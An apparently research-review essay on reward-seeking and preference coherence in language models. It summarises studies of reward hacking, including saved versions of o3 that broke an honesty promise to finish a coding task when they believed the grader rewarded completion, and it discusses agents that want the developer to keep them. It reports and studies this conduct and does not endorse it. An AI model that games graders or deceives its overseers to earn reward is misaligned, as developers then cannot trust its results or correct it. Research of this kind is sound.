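Suppose a developer scores a coding agent by how many tests its program passes and how highly another AI system rates the program. An agent that wants reward will try to pass the tests and please the rater. An agent with some distant aim of its own may do the same, because a high score protects its influence after training. A third may want only for programs to pass tests and raters to be pleased. All three can earn the highest score.

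The third agent has a collection of narrower drives, which is harder to maintain when training is varied. If developers use only three ways of scoring, three drives may be enough. If new ways of scoring keep appearing, the agent will do badly until it learns another drive, and in the meantime training may strengthen a more general goal that already covers the new case. But habits need less thought, so they may be quicker and more reliable in familiar situations. Also, training can only strengthen what the agent already does sometimes. If a language model never tries the behaviour that would score highest, it may keep motives it picked up from human writing.

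*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how training can spread a trait that it doesn't reward. The explanation uses the Price equation from biology, according to which selection changes the average of a trait by

covariance of the trait with fitness / average fitness.

The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness. Suppose 20% of an agent's answers show some trait. Those answers get an average reward of 0.7 and the others get 0.5, so the overall average is 0.54. If training then scales each kind of answer's share in proportion to its reward, the share with the trait rises to 0.2 × 0.7 / 0.54, or about 26%.

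In an experiment on a very simple agent, reward depended only on the quality of an action. Some actions could also show a trait that had no effect on reward. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. If no available action showed the trait, it couldn't change.

A motive can spread in the same way. If the agents that cooperate best at some stage of training happen to care about their partners, caring will become more common. If they care about reward instead, or only have a habit of cooperating, that motive or habit will spread. The reward is the same in each case, so the result depends on which motives were present and how closely each was linked to cooperation.

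### Evidence that models learn to seek reward

A model can reward hack, or earn reward by unintended means, without thinking about reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a program in a boat-racing game that went round in circles because this scored points, though it had no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking. For example, a language model might consider cheating on a test, decide that the grader would catch it, and solve the problem honestly.

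To tell what a model is pursuing, we therefore need to change what it believes earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) did this with saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. These versions had learned to solve problems through reinforcement learning but had received no safety training.

The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the other, they described the opposite. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The table shows how often they broke it.

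| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on its belief about what the grader rewards. Before it read any documents, it already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so believing that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest, even though it had read in the same documents that the company's leaders wanted the task done.

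Højmark and colleagues put these beliefs into documents because a model might treat a preference stated in its instructions as a test. The documents also had to say that the grader and another party wanted different things, because in early trials that described only one party's wishes, models tended to assume that the others agreed. The researchers tried the improved method on three models that they had trained to please either the grader, users or the company's leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

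The tests also covered harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader on average. Their responses to conflicts between other parties, such as users and European law, changed much less, so they had not just become more willing to follow any document they read.

This is fairly direct evidence that training can make reward a goal that guides behaviour across tasks. But it comes from one training run, and most of the tasks involved coding. The method also can't show whether reward is a final goal or a means to something else.

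Results on other models are mixed. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models on a varied set of coding tasks that allowed cheating. The models then cheated on tasks with a different structure, and both sought reward more than they had before training. But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method of Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. To test whether task variety causes reward-seeking when it appears, researchers could train copies of one model on few or many kinds of task, with the same total amount of training, and compare them.

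### A reward-seeker among other agents

In the simulations by DiGiovanni and colleagues, the single goal that replaced many habits was an attitude to other agents. Evidence from language models suggests that the single goal could instead be reward itself. A reward-seeker's attitude to others would then depend on how it believed it was being scored. It would help its partner if it believed its score was the sum of both payoffs, and harm its partner if it believed its score was its own payoff minus its partner's.

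Suppose three agents each learn to cooperate in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma that rewards them for the total payoff. One has a habit of cooperating, one cares about its partner, and one wants reward. The table shows what each would do next if it knew how it was being scored.

| What the agent learned | Same game, scored on its own payoff | New game, scored on the total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of cooperating | Cooperates | Unclear |
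| Concern for its partner | Cooperates | Helps its partner |
| A desire for reward | Defects | Helps its partner |

Researchers could distinguish the habit from the two goals by testing the agent in a new game, and concern for the partner from desire for reward by changing the scoring. They could also use the method of Højmark and colleagues, teaching two copies of a trained agent opposite beliefs about which payoffs count.

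Reward is one of several simple goals that fit training well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because the goal is simple and doesn't require the agent to reason about any further purpose. The same is true of other goals close to selection, such as wanting to be the model that the developer keeps. In population-based training, these goals can conflict. An agent that wanted the developer to copy it would give up points to harm its rivals if that made it rank first, but an agent that wanted a high score would not.

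Competition might also favour an attitude to others, such as spite, over reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* treats reward-seeking as a strategy that always does well in training, at least if the model is capable enough. But if an agent's reward is its own profit, a reward-seeker is self-interested. Self-interest can lose to spite when agents see each other's goals, as it did in the two-firm market. A capable profit-seeker might threaten to produce more, but a rival that knew its goal would expect it to back down.

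Even a model that always seeks reward may not have one complete utility function. Within a task, reward ranks the possible results. But if the model meets a chess game and a coding problem in separate episodes, it never has to trade points in one for points in the other, so training gives it no reason to settle on an exchange rate. Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to vary with context, so a model might think about graders when it writes code and follow other habits in conversation. A desire for reward also doesn't determine what the model should do when nobody is scoring it.

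## Are AI models' choices becoming more coherent?

If training gives a model a single goal, its choices should be consistent with each other even when they concern unrelated things. Researchers test this by asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, often thousands of times. More capable models tend to do better on these tests, but how much better depends on what a study counts as coherence. Competition with other agents is only one of many possible causes of this improvement.

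### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, "A" or "B". Models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in both orders, usually ten times each. There were nearly 125,000 possible pairs, so they used an algorithm to pick the most informative ones.

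They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. Each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation around it, with standard deviation σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a large positive difference into one near 100%. If a kayak has an average utility of 1, a parrot has 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose the kayak 76% of the time. A utility function fits well if it predicts choices that the researchers left out when they fitted it.

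Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and found that the fit was better in models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge. They also checked random sets of three outcomes for circular preferences. Choosing by coin toss would produce circular preferences in a quarter of such sets, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1%.

The researchers tested whether models follow expected utility by offering them gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. More capable models came closer to valuing each gamble at the average utility of its possible results, weighted by probability. This also held when a model had to estimate the probabilities itself, for example by judging who was likely to win an election.

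When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and another sum up to five years later, however, its answers fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over the first months of delay and more slowly afterwards. This curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. It implies inconsistent choices, because preferences can reverse as the payments get closer. If a delay of t months divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1t, then $1,500 in a year is worth only $682 now, so the agent takes $1,000 today. If both payments are five years further away, the $1,500 is worth $183 and the $1,000 is worth $143, so the agent plans to wait for the larger payment. When the time comes, it will change its mind and take the $1,000, much like Laibson's consumer. The curve predicts this reversal, but Mazeika and colleagues did not observe it because they tested only choices that included an immediate payment.

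### A good fit can hide unstable answers

Suppose a model chooses between pairs drawn from a holiday, a kayak and a parrot. It picks the holiday over either of the others, in either order. Between the kayak and the parrot, it picks whichever comes first, so averaged over both orders it chooses the kayak half the time. A utility function that gives the kayak and the parrot the same utility, and the holiday a much higher one, therefore fits the averages almost perfectly, even though the model's choice in one of the three pairs depends entirely on the order.

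Mazeika and colleagues interpret such answers as indifference, since the models had no way to answer "no preference". They found that treating the answers as ties made the models' other choices easier to predict, which supports this interpretation. We could test it further by adding $10 to the kayak, as with the violin and the boat. A model that still picked the first option might have a gap in its preferences or might just be following a habit.

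Some models' choices depend heavily on the order in which the options are presented. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney. Swapping the order in which the patients were described changed 36% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's choices and 7% of DeepSeek-R1's. A hospital that asked only once would get the model's answer for one order, not an average over both.

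Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models survey questions and varied the answer format, for example by listing the options in reverse. This often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. They also re-examined Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which did not replicate when the model could say that it was indifferent. This casts doubt on what the fitted utilities reveal about particular values, but it doesn't explain why larger models have fewer circular preferences.

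Mazeika and colleagues had tried other changes of format, such as translating the questions, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and putting long passages of programming text before the questions. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same. Both results can be right, because a ranking of hundreds of outcomes can stay almost the same while many close choices flip.

Longer answers are a harder test of coherence. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the values models express in short and long answers. A utility function fitted to one-letter answers may therefore poorly predict what a model does when it writes at length. In Mazeika and colleagues' own test with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

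### Improving one of the options

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models respond consistently when an option gets better. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each. They compared all seven versions with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a better version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse version over that same alternative.

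When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. But when they compared each version with an unrelated outcome, the rate at which they chose it rose or stayed level throughout only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences, ordered from worst to best. For example, a model might choose the seven versions 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% of the time. This sequence fails because of the small dip at the fifth step, even though a curve that never falls explains more than 99.9% of its variation. In the experiment, such curves explained 93% of the variation on average.

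The test is so strict that about 40% of sequences would fail even if each of the six steps had a 92% chance of going the right way. But not all the failures were small. The models usually gave nearly the same answer in all 20 trials, so a dip could mean that a model went from choosing the fourth version over a rival in nearly every trial to rejecting the fifth just as consistently.

The table shows the percentage of sequences that passed, with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off and on.

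| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, while size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4 in both conditions.

A model can also score high by ignoring the improvements. If it rejects all seven versions in favour of a rival, it passes because its sequence never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curve was nearly flat, so part of its score may reflect insensitivity to the improvements rather than coherence.

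Ajayi and colleagues also tested a version of GLM-4.5 from before post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Only 10.1% of its sequences passed, compared with 79.5% after post-training. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a before-and-after comparison, but the researchers scored the two versions differently. For the earlier version, they used the exact probability of each answer, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure. For the later one, they counted actual answers, which are often identical from step to step. Curves that never fall fitted both versions' results about equally well. Even with identical scoring, the comparison couldn't show that competition made the model more coherent, because post-training changes many things at once.

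### Tests on models from 2026

Models might choose differently if their choices had consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two questions or two work assignments, then answer the question or start the assignment they chose. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are capable but older than the strongest models of late 2026.

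More capable models had fewer circular preferences among questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Some models strongly tended to pick the option in a particular position, which can create circular preferences by itself. When the researchers excluded those models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions. For work assignments, it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues argue that the excluded models should count, because a preference that depends on position is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for describing behaviour, but a model could stop favouring one position just by paying more attention to what the options are, without developing an overall goal.

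A utility function can also predict a model's choices without predicting how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. But using the models' preferences as incentives had no reliable effect on their task performance.

Some of the remaining inconsistency has a pattern. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models two kinds of factual question, which of two jokes was funnier, and which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

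Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself. For example, a model could answer each question from the point of view of one of the tutor's three pupils, chosen at random. Two of the three pupils prefer timetable Y to X, two prefer Z to Y, and two prefer X to Z, so the model would make each of these choices two thirds of the time. Every answer would come from a consistent ranking, but the model's most frequent choices would form a circle.

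A model with a single ranking and equally noisy judgements of every item would choose Z over X at least two thirds of the time if it chose Z over Y and Y over X that often. Chawla and colleagues found significant departures from this pattern in every model and task, even when they kept the wording and order fixed. These departures don't fully rule out the kind of utility function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because it allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. But no such function can produce a circle like the one among the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

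The number of rankings that best explained the answers varied widely by model and topic. On the self-driving car dilemmas, it was effectively one for Gemma 4 31B and almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. On jokes, the number was about three for Gemma 4 31B, so a model can seem to have one set of values in one area and several in another.

How much noise a study allows also affects whether it finds a single ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) describes a test in which models judge which of two moral principles, drawn from a set of seven, is worse to violate. Under the test's lenient standard, a model's choices must agree with some ranking at least half of the time for every pair of principles. The strict standard raises this to 90%. A model that followed one ranking in 80% of its answers and the reverse ranking in the rest would meet only the lenient standard.

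Another possible test adds a third option and checks whether the odds of choosing the first over the second stay the same, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) do in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Failing this test isn't always a sign of incoherence, as the shore bird's choices among its prey showed.

### Consistent and random errors

A model that fails at a task may be pursuing the wrong goal consistently, or it may be doing something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these possibilities by asking models the same questions at least 30 times. They divided the error into two parts:

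error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". In the table, the right answer is 10, and each model gives its two answers equally often.

| | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
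|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 11 and 15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Stronger model | 9 and 13 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The stronger model's answers vary no more than the weaker model's. Random variation makes up a larger share of its error only because it has less bias.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The random share of the models' errors was larger when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Because difficult questions take longer, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. A larger share of the errors was still random in the long attempts, although they were about as accurate as the short ones.

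Among the Qwen3 models, the random share fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

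These results may be compatible with Ajayi and colleagues' finding that reasoning usually helps. More reasoning may help on average, while an unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Hägele and colleagues also found that giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share of its error, for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduces the random share too. If the stronger model in the table averaged four answers each time, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and the random share of its error from 80% to 50%.

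Random error is different from incoherent preference. The tutor's preferences are circular, but she makes the same choices every time, so her answers have no variance. An agent that wants only to maximize profit but makes random arithmetic mistakes has coherent preferences and a lot of variance. So larger models could become less circular in simple choices while a growing share of their mistakes on hard tasks is random.

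### Training a model towards a given utility function

Developers can also train a model to follow a utility function directly. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, started with GPT-4o, which cooperated in almost every game they tried and hardly responded to changes in the payoffs. Prompting it to be self-interested or moral did not make it respond reliably either.

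The researchers then created 400 examples of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first, each with different payoffs. They calculated the best strategy for a self-interested agent and trained one copy of GPT-4o on the reasoning and the answers. They trained another copy the same way on the choices of homo moralis, an agent that gives weight to what would happen if its partner acted as it does. Neither copy played against anyone during training.

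| How often the model | GPT-4o | Self-interested copy | Moral copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when it moves first | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after its partner has cooperated | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Returns money in a trust game | 95% | 55% | 88% |

The self-interested copy learned to defect as second mover, where defecting always earns more, but as first mover it kept cooperating against its own interest. In one version of the game, each player got 45 for mutual cooperation and 15 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 90 and a lone cooperator 10. The copy estimated a 50% chance that its partner would cooperate if the copy cooperated, and a 47% chance if the copy defected. By these estimates, cooperating would earn 27.5 on average and defecting about 50, but the copy cooperated every time.

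The training also carried over only partly to new games. A self-interested agent would never return money in the trust game, but the self-interested copy did so more than half the time. In a bargaining game, it always refused an offer of 15 points, although refusing left it with 10. Lu and colleagues estimated each copy's weight on the moral term. The moral copy's weight was 0.41, near its target of 0.5. The self-interested copy's was 0.17, further from its target of zero than GPT-4o's 0.05.

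Still, the two copies differed in ways the examples had not covered. When family members were on board, the self-interested copy became less willing to buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people, while the moral copy's answers stayed the same. Training without opponents can therefore move a model towards a chosen utility function, although 400 examples were not enough to make its behaviour fully consistent.

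Less specific training may have a similar effect. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which it optimized for science, mathematics and programming, behaved much like self-interested agents in these games without the special examples. Their actions also fitted their beliefs about their partners better than GPT-4o's did.

### How to isolate the effect of competition

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that systems of many agents will add to the pressure towards coherence, because each model must be predictable enough for others to plan around it. Models plausibly do need to be predictable when they work together, but in games such as rock-paper-scissors, an agent does better if others can't predict it. Predictability also doesn't require coherent preferences. The pizza eater's choices are circular but easy to predict, which makes her easy to exploit.

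None of the studies above compares the same model before and after it trained against other agents. Most compare models that differ in size, data and training methods. Piche and colleagues trained language models against copies of themselves, but measured how greedy the models became, not whether their choices fitted one utility function.

A suitable experiment would start with several identical copies of a model. One group would train through self-play, as in *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains language models on zero-sum games. A second would play the same games against a fixed opponent, and a third would use the same amount of computation to practise tasks without an opponent. A fourth would face opponents that could offer trades and profit from any circular preferences in the group's models.

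The researchers would test every copy before and after training on choices unrelated to the games, including gambles and improved options. They would need to keep the wording and the amount of reasoning the same, because both affect the results. They would also need to repeat the training several times, because runs can differ by chance. If all four groups improved equally, general practice would be the likely cause. If self-play helped more than playing a fixed opponent, that would suggest that adaptive opponents make the difference. If only the fourth group improved, the threat of exploitation would be the best explanation. Testing that group on goods it had never traded would then show whether it had become coherent in general or had only learned to refuse certain trades.
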